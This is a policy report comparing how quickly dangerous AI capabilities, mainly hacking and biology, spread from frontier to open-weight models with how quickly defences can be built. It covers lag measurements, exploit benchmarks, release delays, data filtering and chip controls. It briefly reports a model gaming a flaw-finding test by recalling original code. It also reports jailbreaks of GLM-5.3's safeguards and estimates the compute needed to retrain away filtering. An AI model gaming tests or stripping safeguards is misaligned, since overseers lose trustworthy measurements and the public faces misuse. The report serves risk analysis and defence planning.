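# The Speed of Societal Hardening Compared with the Speed of AI Capability Diffusion

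## What is being compared, and why does timing matter?

An artificial intelligence capability that first appears in a few expensive systems, such as finding exploitable flaws in software, later appears in systems that anyone can copy. Researchers call this spread diffusion. Societal hardening is the work that reduces the harm when some of the people who gain the capability want to misuse it. It includes repairing software, cleaning the air in buildings, stockpiling masks, building vaccine plants and watching for outbreaks. Diffusion and hardening run at different speeds, and the difference determines how long attackers can use a new tool before the defence against it is in place. This difference matters most for cyberattacks and for pandemics, engineered or natural, because a single event can do enormous damage and some defences take years to build.

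A *frontier model* is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Users usually reach it only through its developer's servers, as they did with OpenAI's GPT-4 in 2023. An *open-weight model* is one that anyone can download, run and modify, because its developer has published its parameters, the numbers learned in training that determine its behaviour. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot published in July 2026, is an example. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint document of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, describes such releases as one-directional, because a developer can open a closed model at any time but nobody can recall the copies of an open one. An open model's built-in refusals also don't last long, because a competent team can train them away and republish the altered version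 for people without that skill to download.

*Restriction* means any measure that keeps a capability from potential attackers, such as closed weights, vetted access, delayed release or chip controls. Z.AI temporarily restricted its GLM-5.3 model by letting vetted security partners test it first, then opening wider access through its servers, and publishing the weights last. *Hardening* means any measure that makes attacks fail or do less damage, whoever has the model. For example, a hospital with its own backup power keeps running through an attack on the electricity grid, whether the attackers used a frontier model, an open model or no model.

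Much of the literature uses "resilience" for what this report calls hardening. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines resilience as the ability of societal systems to resist, absorb, recover from and adapt to shocks, and describes current efforts to build it for AI as "uneven and largely untested". Tse and colleagues tie the decision to release a model to society's resilience. In their account, the same model can be safe to publish in one society and unsafe in another, or unsafe this year and safe later, depending on how much harm the society can absorb at the time.

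### Why restriction delays more than it denies

The central argument about timing comes from *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, a 2025 essay by the policy researcher Helen Toner. Toner accepts most of the case for alarm, including that AI may soon make it much easier to hack critical infrastructure or release a novel bioweapon, that there are enough people who would try, and that one success could be catastrophic. But Toner rejects the usual conclusion that the only way to manage the risk is to keep models with these capabilities out of general circulation indefinitely.

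Building the best model gets more expensive every year, but once somebody has reached a given level of performance, the cost of reaching it again falls quickly. According to Toner, a task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip only a couple of years later.

Pilz, Heim and Brown had explained the mechanism earlier, in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023). Over time, chips deliver more computation per dollar, and better algorithms need less computation for the same result. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Together, these trends have an "access effect", which lets more actors afford a given level of performance, and a "performance effect", which lets each actor get more for the same money. The biggest spenders therefore tend to be the first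 to reach new capabilities, including dangerous ones, and everyone else reaches them later.

How fast training costs fall is uncertain. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an essay from the research group Epoch AI, gives a best guess that the computation needed to train a model of fixed capability falls tenfold a year, with an 80% range from twofold to fiftyfold. At constant chip prices, a training run that costs $100 million today would cost $1 million in two years at the best-guess rate, $25 million at the slow end of the range and $40,000 at the fast end. The essay also notes that part of the measured gain may come from algorithms that help mainly at large scale, in which case small actors would benefit less than these rates suggest.

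But an attacker doesn't need to train a model if one developer with enough money is willing to publish one. The attacker then has to cover only the cost of running it, which is also falling. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) combined historical price records with test results and found that the price of reaching a fixed score on tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics fell by a factor of about five to ten a year between 2024 and 2025. On one science test, the price fell about 31-fold a year for the highest scores and 1.7-fold for the lowest. Frontier training costs, by contrast, are growing by a factor of 3.5 a year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026).

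Toner uses these two opposed trends to distinguish two kinds of policy target. A *frontier target* is whatever system is the most advanced at the time. Few organisations can build it, and they need vast, conspicuous computing clusters, so a government can hope to keep track of them. A *fixed-capability target* is a particular level of ability, such as being able to help a novice hack the power grid. More people can reach that level every year, so any regime that tries to stop them has to become more intrusive. Chip export controls, for example, can plausibly limit who assembles several hundred thousand processors, but they cannot prevent somebody from putting eight in a basement. Misuse is mostly a fixed-capability problem, because a power grid that a given level of skill can bring down stays vulnerable to that skill however far the frontier advances.

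Toner compares AI with nuclear weapons. Nuclear nonproliferation has worked tolerably well, and the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* attributes its enforceability to a physical bottleneck, enriched uranium. Toner asks the reader to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept falling until the traces in an ordinary plot of land were enough. Inspectors would then have to monitor everyone with such a plot.

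### The adaptation buffer

If restriction can delay attackers' access to a dangerous capability but probably cannot prevent it permanently, the value of the delay depends on how defenders use it. Toner calls this delay the *adaptation buffer*, the period in which defenders know that a capability is coming but attackers cannot yet freely obtain it. Pilz and colleagues had earlier used "critical period" to mean much the same thing.

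The buffer has two parts. *Advance warning* runs from when somebody could first foresee the capability to when a frontier model shows it. The *diffusion lag* runs from then until an open-weight model matches it, which on recent evidence takes months rather than years. Forecasters and testers can lengthen the warning by spotting a capability sooner. Companies can lengthen the lag by holding back open release for longer, and Toner favours limited delay but opposes permanent denial. In 2025, Toner thought the buffer had already begun for one capability, helping novices create known pathogens, because OpenAI had reported that its models were close to giving meaningful help.

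Some people object that the frontier is what counts, because defenders can use the newest model against attackers who have only last year's. Toner agrees that this works to some extent and treats it as one of several uses of the buffer. Pilz and colleagues are more doubtful about biology, where even a very capable protein-prediction model might fail to find a cure for a toxic agent that a somewhat weaker model helped design. The advantage also depends on someone using the stronger model in time.

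Toner acknowledges that the argument establishes less than its title might suggest. A buffer may be too short for the necessary adaptation. A new technique might suddenly make models that people have already downloaded much better at hacking, leaving almost no buffer. Toner also limits the argument to misuse by people and doesn't claim that adaptation would cope with AI systems that escape human control. The argument does establish that the length of the delay and the speed of the defence have to be considered together.

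### What adaptation consists of

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) gives the most useful scheme for what defenders might do with the time. It traces harm from AI through five links: a capability is developed, it diffuses, someone uses it dangerously, that use causes an initial harm, and the harm leads to a wider impact. Measures at the first two links change which capabilities exist and who has them. Adaptation takes those as given and works on the remaining three.

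Their running example is a criminal who uses AI to write spear-phishing messages, which are fraudulent emails tailored to particular employees, to steal secrets from an arms manufacturer. *Avoidance* makes the attempt harder or less attractive, for instance by keeping staff names and contact details off the internet. *Defence* lowers the chance that emails that do arrive will succeed, through training, warning tools, or a rule that very few people can open the most sensitive files. *Remedy* limits the harm after the theft, for instance if the company has planted false documents among the real ones so that the buyer cannot rely on them. For an attack on infrastructure, avoidance could include international cooperation to catch the attackers, defence could include AI tools that find and patch flaws, and remedy could include rehearsed plans for restarting the grid.

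Restriction acts on the diffusion link of this chain. Hardening covers defence, remedy, and avoidance measures that keep necessary materials out of attackers' reach, such as the screening of synthetic DNA orders. Threatening attackers with prison is also avoidance, but it isn't hardening because it makes nothing harder to break. Bernardi and colleagues want both restriction and hardening, but they object that work on advanced AI has focused heavily on the first two links. They say measures there become less feasible as costs fall, and also block good uses along with bad ones.

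They also describe adaptation as a cycle of identifying and assessing a risk, choosing a response, carrying it out, and measuring whether it worked. They define resilience as a society's capacity to keep repeating this cycle. The cycle can be very slow. For example, decades passed between wide understanding that smoking kills and effective measures against it.

### Counting the months of exposure

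That cycle supplies the defenders' side of the comparison. *Recognition lag* is the time it takes to get to a decision to harden. *Build-out time* runs from the decision until the defence covers enough of what it is meant to protect, and the two together make up *hardening time*. The *exposure period* is the time by which hardening time exceeds the adaptation buffer:

Exposure period = (recognition lag + build-out time) − (advance warning + diffusion lag), or zero if the result is negative.

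The clock starts for both sides when somebody could first foresee the capability. In two hypothetical examples of the calculation, defenders get one month of warning and the diffusion lag is six months.

| Months | Runs from | Runs until | Software fix | Refitting of buildings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advance warning | capability foreseeable | frontier model shows it | 1 | 1 |
| Diffusion lag | frontier model shows it | open-weight model matches it | 6 | 6 |
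| Recognition lag | capability foreseeable | decision to harden | 2 | 18 |
| Build-out time | decision to harden | coverage is sufficient | 3 | 36 |
| **Exposure period** | | | **0** | **47** |

The software fix takes five months and the buffer is seven, so the fix is ready two months early. The buildings take 54 months, which leaves 47 months when the capability is freely available and the defence is incomplete. Six more months of restriction would shorten that gap to 41 months but would not help the software case.

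Advance warning and recognition lag both start when forecasters first see a capability coming. If forecasters see it six months earlier but the government still makes its decision on the same date, both periods grow by six months and exposure does not change. Toner's second way of lengthening the buffer therefore helps only if somebody acts on the forecast.

What counts as "sufficient coverage" is also a judgment. Defences usually spread gradually, and a fix installed on 80% of machines leaves the other 20% vulnerable. Publishing a software fix can even help attackers, who study it to learn what it repairs. The *patch gap* is the time between when attackers can see a fix and when it is installed on users' machines. Build-out is not complete until enough of those machines have the fix.

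The formula also assumes that attackers wait for a downloadable model, but the best-equipped ones may not. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) presents a mathematical model of release policy in which a private head start helps defenders only if they deploy protection before both the public release and the day adversaries obtain an adequate substitute some other way. For example, adversaries could steal the weights or obtain a comparable foreign model. The buffer against a state intelligence agency may therefore be shorter than the diffusion lag suggests.

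For most other people the error is in the opposite direction, because being able to download a capability is not enough to carry out an attack. Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised processors to run Kimi K3, so few of the people who can download it can run it at full size. An attacker with the hardware still has to choose a target, get in, stay in and avoid detection, and, as Commey notes, test performance measures only the start of that sequence. A biological attack would also need materials and laboratory work. Exposure therefore measures opportunity, and the harm depends on who uses that opportunity and how competently. Forty-seven months of exposure could pass without an attack, and a thief with a copy of a closed model could do serious damage even when the formula gives an exposure of zero.

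## How long before a frontier capability can be downloaded?

In most measurements from 2026, the diffusion lag is four to seven months, though the figure depends on what the researchers tested and how strictly they defined a match.

### How researchers measure the lag

Researchers score many models on one scale, then find the date when a closed model first reached a given open model's score. The lag is the time between that date and the open model's release. On a chart of capability against time, it is the horizontal distance between the lines for the best closed and best open models.

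Building the scale is the hard part, because models of different generations seldom take the same tests. Nearly every leading model of 2026 gets full marks on an exam that challenged the models of 2023. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) addresses this with item response theory, a method from educational testing. It jointly estimates each test's difficulty and each model's ability, so a model's score accounts for how hard its tests were. GPT-5 scores 150 on this scale, and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight months later, scores 158.

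Epoch AI's early estimate of the lag was about a year. In October 2025, it used the ECI to calculate an average lag of 3.5 months since the start of 2023, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. The lag varied widely over that period. DeepSeek-V2, a Chinese open model, matched GPT-4 about 14 months after GPT-4's release. But in mid-2024, Meta's open Llama 3.1-405B scored level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then the best closed model, and there was no gap until OpenAI released o1-mini that September.

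Epoch AI repeated the exercise in May 2026 and found a lag of four months. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the best open model available and found the last date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. It recalculated the index many times on random resamples of the test scores and applied a lenient standard, counting an open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations. When it required the open model's actual score to be higher, the lag grew to six months.

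The estimated lag depends on the standard used, as Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 shows. Released in April 2026, it scored 151.6, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released the previous November, scored 153.5. On the scores alone, Kimi K2.6 was at least five months behind. But the uncertainty range around its score ran from 148 to 159, so the lenient standard could treat it as level with newer models.

Epoch AI's estimate rose from 3.5 months to four after it changed its method, and four months lies inside the earlier confidence interval, so the increase does not show that the gap widened. The day-by-day method also counts the wait between open releases. If nobody publishes a better open model for a month, the lag grows by a month.

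### Measurements of hacking ability

A general index can obscure hacking ability, the one skill that matters to an attacker, so several groups have measured it separately. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) compares open and closed models on short tasks and on simulated networks.

The 70 short tasks cover skills such as finding flaws in software, breaking into websites and cryptography. A data analyst with little security knowledge could typically solve the easiest 18, while the hardest 8 call for ten or more years of experience. Each model got five attempts per task. Z.AI's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well at every level of difficulty as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both released in February. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched a closed model released five months earlier.

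AISI's best-known simulated network, "The Last Ones", imitates a company with about 20 machines. The model starts with a foothold inside and must complete a chain of 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was released just under seven months earlier. AISI treats this result as weaker evidence than the short tasks, because it has few such networks and because a model may stall either from lacking the hacking skill for the next step or from losing track of a long plan. For open models released between January and September 2025, AISI's internal tests had found a lag of six to ten months.

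The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reached a similar answer with different tests. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI downloaded the weights and ran the model on its own servers. One test, ExploitBench, gives a model 41 real flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. For each flaw, the model has to build the most powerful exploit it can, meaning code that uses the flaw to attack. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 similar to Claude Opus 4.6 in hacking but only similar to GPT-5.2, from December 2025, in overall capability.

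Another scale rates tasks by how long they take people. Clark's newsletter *Import AI 452* (2026) describes a study in which ten offensive-security professionals helped estimate how long each hacking task takes a human expert. The researchers then rated each model by the length of task it completes with a 50% success rate. The best models reached tasks that take an expert about three hours, and GLM-5, an earlier Z.AI model, was 5.7 months behind.

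All these open models were well behind the newest closed ones. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), published in July, found that Kimi K3 was the best open model they had tested. It reached step 17 of "The Last Ones" on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading US models. On ExploitBench, it never achieved arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. The leading models achieved it for about 20 of the 41 flaws.

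### GLM-5.3

Z.AI announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026 and held back the weights for two weeks. Baptista and Chen of Reuters reported the company's own results. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on a test of finding and confirming software flaws, about the same as the 83.8% Z.AI reported for Mythos 5, a model Anthropic restricts access to. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4%, compared with 78.0% for Mythos 5. CAISI had measured GLM-5.2 at 21.4% on the same benchmark.

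Z.AI made this advance in about two months. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that the company reused GLM-5.2's base model and attributed the whole gain to further training. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) adds that Z.AI had the model practise cyber tasks in controlled environments. A developer that trains for one skill can therefore close the gap in that skill much faster than a general average suggests.

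In September, Anthropic, which sells competing closed models, published *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), which likened GLM-5.3 to Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview in April as the first model able to build sophisticated exploits from start to finish on its own, so the comparison implies a lag of four to five months. Using simple techniques, the researchers also got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of attempts.

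Anthropic has a commercial reason to stress the dangers of an open rival, but other testers also found a large advance. Fasano and colleagues cite a 17 September assessment in which CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that GLM-5.3's ability to write attack code was more than double its predecessor's, according to *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (日本時事新聞, 2026). The security company Irregular also got its best result so far from an open model. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of Irregular's 13 multistage attack scenarios at least once.

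Irregular's comparison with closed models suggests a longer lag for GLM-5.3 than Anthropic's does. Irregular had seen the same kind of progress in closed models beginning with GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released more than eight months before the GLM-5.3 weights came out. Epoch AI's estimate falls between the two. Its Cyber ECI applies the index to hacking tests, and Barry reported in October, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, that GLM-5.3 matched the closed frontier of six to seven months earlier.

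| Measurement | Skills | Open model | Closed model it matched | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General | Leading models since 2023 | Various | 3.5 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | Leading models of early 2026 | Various | 4 (6 on the stricter standard) |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | 6 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 |
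| AISI, July 2026 | Short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 |
| AISI, July 2026 | Simulated network attack | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 |
| Fasano and colleagues, September 2026 | Building exploits | GLM-5.3 | Claude Mythos Preview | 4 to 5 |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | Closed frontier | 6 to 7 |

### Why the figures differ, and which way they err

Some of the disagreement comes from the end date used to measure the lag. Counting back six to seven months from the release of the GLM-5.3 weights gives about February 2026, before Mythos Preview existed. Counting back the same period from the publication of Barry's estimate gives March or April, about when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Anthropic's comparison and the Cyber ECI could therefore place GLM-5.3's ability at nearly the same level and still give lags two months apart.

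The measured lag also depends on the choice of tests. The online post *How far do open weights trail the frontier* redrew a chart of the lag using the ECI instead of another composite index, and the curve changed noticeably.

Public test scores and developers' own claims can make open models look closer to the frontier than they are. Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, plausibly because their developers tune them harder to the public ones. CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 fit this pattern. The model scored 75% on SWE-Bench Verified, a public set of programming problems, compared with 81% for GPT-5.5. On PortBench, a programming test that CAISI keeps private, it scored 42% compared with 78%. Its developer, Z.AI, had placed it between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on private programming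 problems.

Memory can also inflate scores. Irregular asked GLM-5.3 to find flaws that testers had planted in open-source code. In about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined, the model had recalled the original code and could compare the altered version with it. Closed models do this too, so the effect on the lag is unclear.

Developers sometimes keep their strongest systems private, so the lag would be longer than the published figures if it were measured from the first internal model with a capability. The extra time helps defenders only if the developer tells them about the capability or lets them use it, as Anthropic did for selected organisations with Mythos Preview.

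Weak elicitation has the opposite effect. Elicitation means getting the best performance out of a model, for example by giving it better tools or instructions. AISI made no special effort on this for the open models and thinks it slightly underestimated them. Once a model's weights are public, anyone can keep improving its tools or train it further, so its ability on release day is a minimum.

The most serious problem for forecasting is that the frontier sometimes jumps. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 produced working exploits from flaws in the Firefox browser only twice in several hundred attempts. Two months after that model's release, Mythos Preview achieved arbitrary code execution on 21 of ExploitBench's 41 flaws, according to Anthropic, while no other model did so on any of them under the same conditions. Many people missed the size of this jump at first. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos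 cyber capabilities overhyped* explains that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 looked alike because both scored close to the maximum on the tests then in use. Scores that close to the maximum also make any lag behind the frontier look shorter than it is.

AISI's four-to-seven-month range compares open models with closed ones from before the jump, and AISI warned that it could not predict how soon open models would make the same jump. On ExploitBench, CAISI scored Mythos Preview at 57.2% in July, when the best open models scored 32% or less. Z.AI scored GLM-5.3 at 54.4% in August. The three-point difference means little, because different testers get somewhat different results from the same benchmark. This evidence is partial, but even a sudden advance at the frontier seems to have reached a downloadable model in under five months.

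### Biology

There is much less evidence on biological capabilities. When CAISI asked models sensitive biological questions, GLM-5.2 answered more of them, and in more detail, than the US models did. But CAISI graded only compliance and the amount of relevant detail, not accuracy, so the result reflects GLM-5.2's safeguards and is only weak evidence of its ability.

General science tests don't settle the matter either. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics, GLM-5.2 scored 91%, the same as Claude Opus 4.8 and a few points below GPT-5.5. The models all score so near the top that the test can no longer separate them. Answering exam questions is also very different from guiding a novice through growing a virus.

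The general lag of four to six months is only a stand-in, though a reasonable one. Lags of similar size occur outside text and code. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, open models were about seven months behind at working out from photographs how to assemble furniture. But AISI cautions against applying its hacking results to other fields. For pandemic defences that take years to build, an error of a few months in the lag hardly changes the exposure period.

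### From the data centre to the desktop, and the cost of a task

The largest open models need data-centre hardware, so there is a second lag before a model with the same ability fits on a consumer graphics card. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models that fit on such a card matched frontier performance within a year. That year includes the time large open models took to catch up with the frontier. If they were then three or four months behind, the move to consumer hardware took at most another eight or nine months.

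Toner's rule of thumb was that a capability takes a couple of years to move from a computing cluster to a gaming chip, so on this evidence the move happens faster. This matters for misuse because a supplier might notice an attacker buying or renting dozens of specialised processors, and that check disappears once a home computer is enough.

Many attackers will simply rent, which is cheap. AISI compared pairs of models on the cost of tasks that both solved every time. Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task, while GLM-5.2, released four months later, cost $6.12. Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, while DeepSeek V4-Pro, released five months later, cost $0.28. These figures use advertised prices and leave out harder tasks, where a cheap model may fail however often the attacker runs it. Running V4-Pro to its full allowance on a simulated network cost about $1.19, but it got less far than the closed models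 that cost $85.

A criminal business can still afford harder work. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had produced working one-click exploits for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The model worked from security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users' browsers.

### From availability to use

Attackers need time to adopt a new model, and this delay is harder to measure than the others because criminals do not publish their methods. For some attackers the delay is negative, because they start before an open model is available. Joshua Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, points to cases Anthropic documented in which criminals and spies misused its closed model to run AI agents through several stages of an intrusion. An open model would let them work without a developer watching them or cutting them off.

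For everyone else, the delay depends partly on what the model cannot yet do. Kimi K3 completed all of "The Last Ones" in one run out of ten, and UK AISI and CAISI concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own. But someone had to direct it and give it access to the network, and the simulated company had no security staff and no penalty for setting off alarms.

The rest depends on how criminals organise their work. Saxe describes an economy of access brokers, payment channels and markets for attack tools, most of which is not limited by any single task. If that is right, agents will help a little at many points, and attacks will probably increase gradually after a release. A newcomer could need months to learn the trade and find partners, while a group that already runs its attacks through AI agents may only have to connect them to the new model, which could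 take days.

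## How much time can restriction buy?

An organised group may need only days to adopt a new open model, so defenders have to do most of their work before its release. Restriction can postpone that release or keep attackers away from closed models in the meantime. Each measure tried so far seems to add between a few days and about six months. The evidence for the longer figures is weak, because nobody can observe when an open model would have appeared without the controls.

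### Vetted access and delayed release

Under vetted access, a developer lets only approved organisations use a model. Anthropic's Mythos 5, for example, is its Fable 5 model without the cybersecurity safeguards, and Baptista and Chen report that only vetted organisations can use it. OpenAI also requires organisations to register before using its models that are best at building exploits, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

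Vetting mainly gives defenders a head start while other developers catch up. It doesn't slow those developers, except perhaps by making the model harder to copy. If Anthropic had sold Mythos Preview to everyone in April, attackers could have used it from the first day, and defenders would have had no head start during the four to five months before GLM-5.3 came close. A closed model with ordinary public accounts offers weaker protection. Saxe points out that hackers who used one had to keep setting up fake accounts, and that the developer's logs could later expose their methods and targets.

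Each day a developer delays releasing a model's weights adds a day to the lag. The main example is Z.AI's two-week delay of GLM-5.3's weights in August 2026. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told Baptista and Chen that, as far as Wagner knew, this was the first time a Chinese developer had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds.

Part of Z.AI's two-week delay may have been normal commercial practice, though. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July and promised the weights for 27 July, 11 days later, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). Compared with that gap, Z.AI's caution added about three days. Even the full two weeks would help only a defender whose fix was nearly ready.

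### Removing dangerous material from training data

A developer who plans to publish a model can try to keep it from ever learning dangerous material, which is harder to reverse than training a finished model to refuse or forget. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), researchers removed text on dual-use biology, which has both peaceful and harmful applications, before training. The resulting models kept their general abilities but scored low on tests that stand in for bioweapons knowledge. They still scored low after the researchers retrained them on up to 300 million tokens (word fragments) of the kind of text that had been removed.

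In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) combined filtering with periodic training that made the model worse at predicting the unwanted text. They used medical knowledge as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge. In a one-billion-parameter model, an attacker needed more than 20 times as many tokens to restore the knowledge as with filtering alone.

The number of training tokens doesn't translate directly into months of delay, but a rough calculation suggests that the need for computing power would not delay an attacker for long. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token. GLM-5.3 uses 40 billion of its parameters for each token, so retraining it on 300 million tokens would take about 7 × 10¹⁹ operations. That is about 50 hours of work for one Nvidia H100 chip at 40% of its peak speed, although a model this large has to be spread over many chips. Twenty times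 as much computation would take 64 such chips about 16 hours.

The attacker would still have to collect the missing texts and know how to retrain a large model. That might take a skilled team weeks and stop most amateurs, but the amateurs could wait for a skilled team to publish its retrained model. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), which studies removing individual tokens instead of whole documents, reaches a more optimistic conclusion: restoring dual-use content would be reasonably efficient for the developer but still quite expensive for an adversary.

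Developers of biological models already filter their training data. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) gives the example of Evo 2, whose developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group of organisms that includes humans. Filtering is less promising against hacking. GLM-5.3 improved at hacking through practice, so its developers could not have prevented the gain by removing a separate body of hacking text.

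### Limits on copying closed models

*Distillation* means training a model on the answers of a more capable one. It lets a developer skip some of the work of figuring out how to produce good answers, so closed developers try to detect and block customers who collect answers in bulk. How long this delays developers who are behind depends on how much they rely on distillation, which is disputed.

Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, has accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model to build Kimi K3 (Stan, 2026, *White House*). Moonshot has denied distilling American models, according to Egypt Independent. Dean Ball of OpenAI says distillation cannot explain K3's performance, although his employer would gain from blaming copying (Flanders-China, *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S. to couple of weeks*).

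The best evidence of a delay comes from a Reuters report of 26 November 2026, published in The Business Times as *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Z.AI had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, that month. An unnamed person familiar with the matter said that increasingly effective safeguards against distillation had partly caused the delay, and that Z.AI then hoped to finish the model by the end of the year. The time gained was therefore about a month, according to a single source.

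Delaying a flagship model doesn't necessarily delay its capabilities either. Three days before the report, Z.AI released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters. The company says a new design lets GLM-5.4 perform as well as models with two to three trillion parameters, and GLM-5.5 was to have about three trillion.

### Chip controls

The United States has restricted China's access to advanced AI chips since October 2022. Chinese companies could still rent the chips abroad, and a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to close that route. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre providing "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China. The threshold is equivalent to about 750 H100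 chips, according to KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026), and linked data centres count as one. Data centres already above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence.

People familiar with Moonshot's plans told Reuters that the company expects the gap between its major releases to grow from the usual six months to 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. KIberblick calculates that Kimi K4 would then arrive in mid-2027.

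Doubling the interval between Moonshot's releases would less than double the diffusion lag. If Moonshot is the only open developer that matters and each of its releases is equally far behind the frontier, the lag is the time Moonshot needs to catch up plus the wait for its next release, which averages half the interval. Going from six months to 12 therefore adds three months on average, and six months for a capability that just missed a release. Releases by other developers would reduce this gain, while a lack of computing power would increase it if it also made Moonshot's models weaker.

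Moonshot may keep some access. Kratsios also said that the company had acquired servers with banned Nvidia chips and used others in Thailand. *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026) describes a contract for 32 servers with banned chips inside China, though Moonshot disputes the documents. *China just erased America's AI lead* (Axios, 2026) reports extensive smuggling networks.

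Kimi K3 is ambiguous evidence of how much controls delay AI development. According to Fortune (2026), many observers, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had expected a Chinese model that close to the frontier about six months later than K3 arrived. Its early arrival shows that nearly four years of controls had achieved less than these observers thought, but K3 might have come even earlier without the controls.

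Chip controls also work only on models that developers have not yet trained. Saxe notes that anyone can run GLM-5.2 privately on eight H200 chips, about a hundredth of the number that triggers the new rule. And the rule formally withdrew most of a January 2025 regulation that would have added export controls on certain model weights.

### Why the gains shrink

Pilz and colleagues express the underlying process in a short formula. A developer's investment *i* buys an amount of computation that depends on the price performance of hardware, *f*ₕ. Algorithms turn that computation into performance *p* with an efficiency *f*ₐ:

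*p* = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*))

Both functions improve over time, so the investment needed for a fixed performance keeps falling.

The same reasoning gives a rough estimate of how long a cut in computing power delays a developer. If controls leave a developer with 1/*k* of the computation it would have had, and the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of *g* each year, the developer reaches that capability log *k* / log *g* years late. The table uses Epoch AI's best guess for *g* and both ends of its range.

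| Yearly fall in computation needed | Delay if controls halve a developer's computation | Delay if controls cut it to a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 12 months | 40 months |
| Tenfold | 3.6 months | 12 months |
| Fiftyfold | 2 months | 7 months |

At the best-guess rate, a government would have to take away 90% of a developer's computing power to gain a year. It would also have to maintain the cut, because smuggling or a new source of chips would shorten the delay.

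Meanwhile the leaders move ahead, helped by the performance effect and growing budgets. GPT-3 cost OpenAI about $4.6 million to train in 2020, and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million in 2023. Chip controls can therefore widen the gap between leaders and followers even though each capability still reaches the followers. That may be enough for a government competing with China, but protection against misuse depends only on how long the controls delay each capability from reaching the followers.

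Pilz and colleagues note that frontier developers increasingly keep their algorithmic advances secret, so followers may improve more slowly than the formula assumes. They also note that some dangerous capabilities may need little computation. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about a thousandth as much computation to train as GPT-3. Limits on large clusters would hardly delay a specialised biological model that needs so little.

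### The case for strict nonproliferation

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue for much stronger restriction. They think states can deter one another, but terrorists are less predictable, so states have to limit what terrorists can do. They also think publicly releasing a model that could help build weapons of mass destruction could be far worse than a rival superpower stealing it, because a release is irreversible and reaches the people most likely to use the model.

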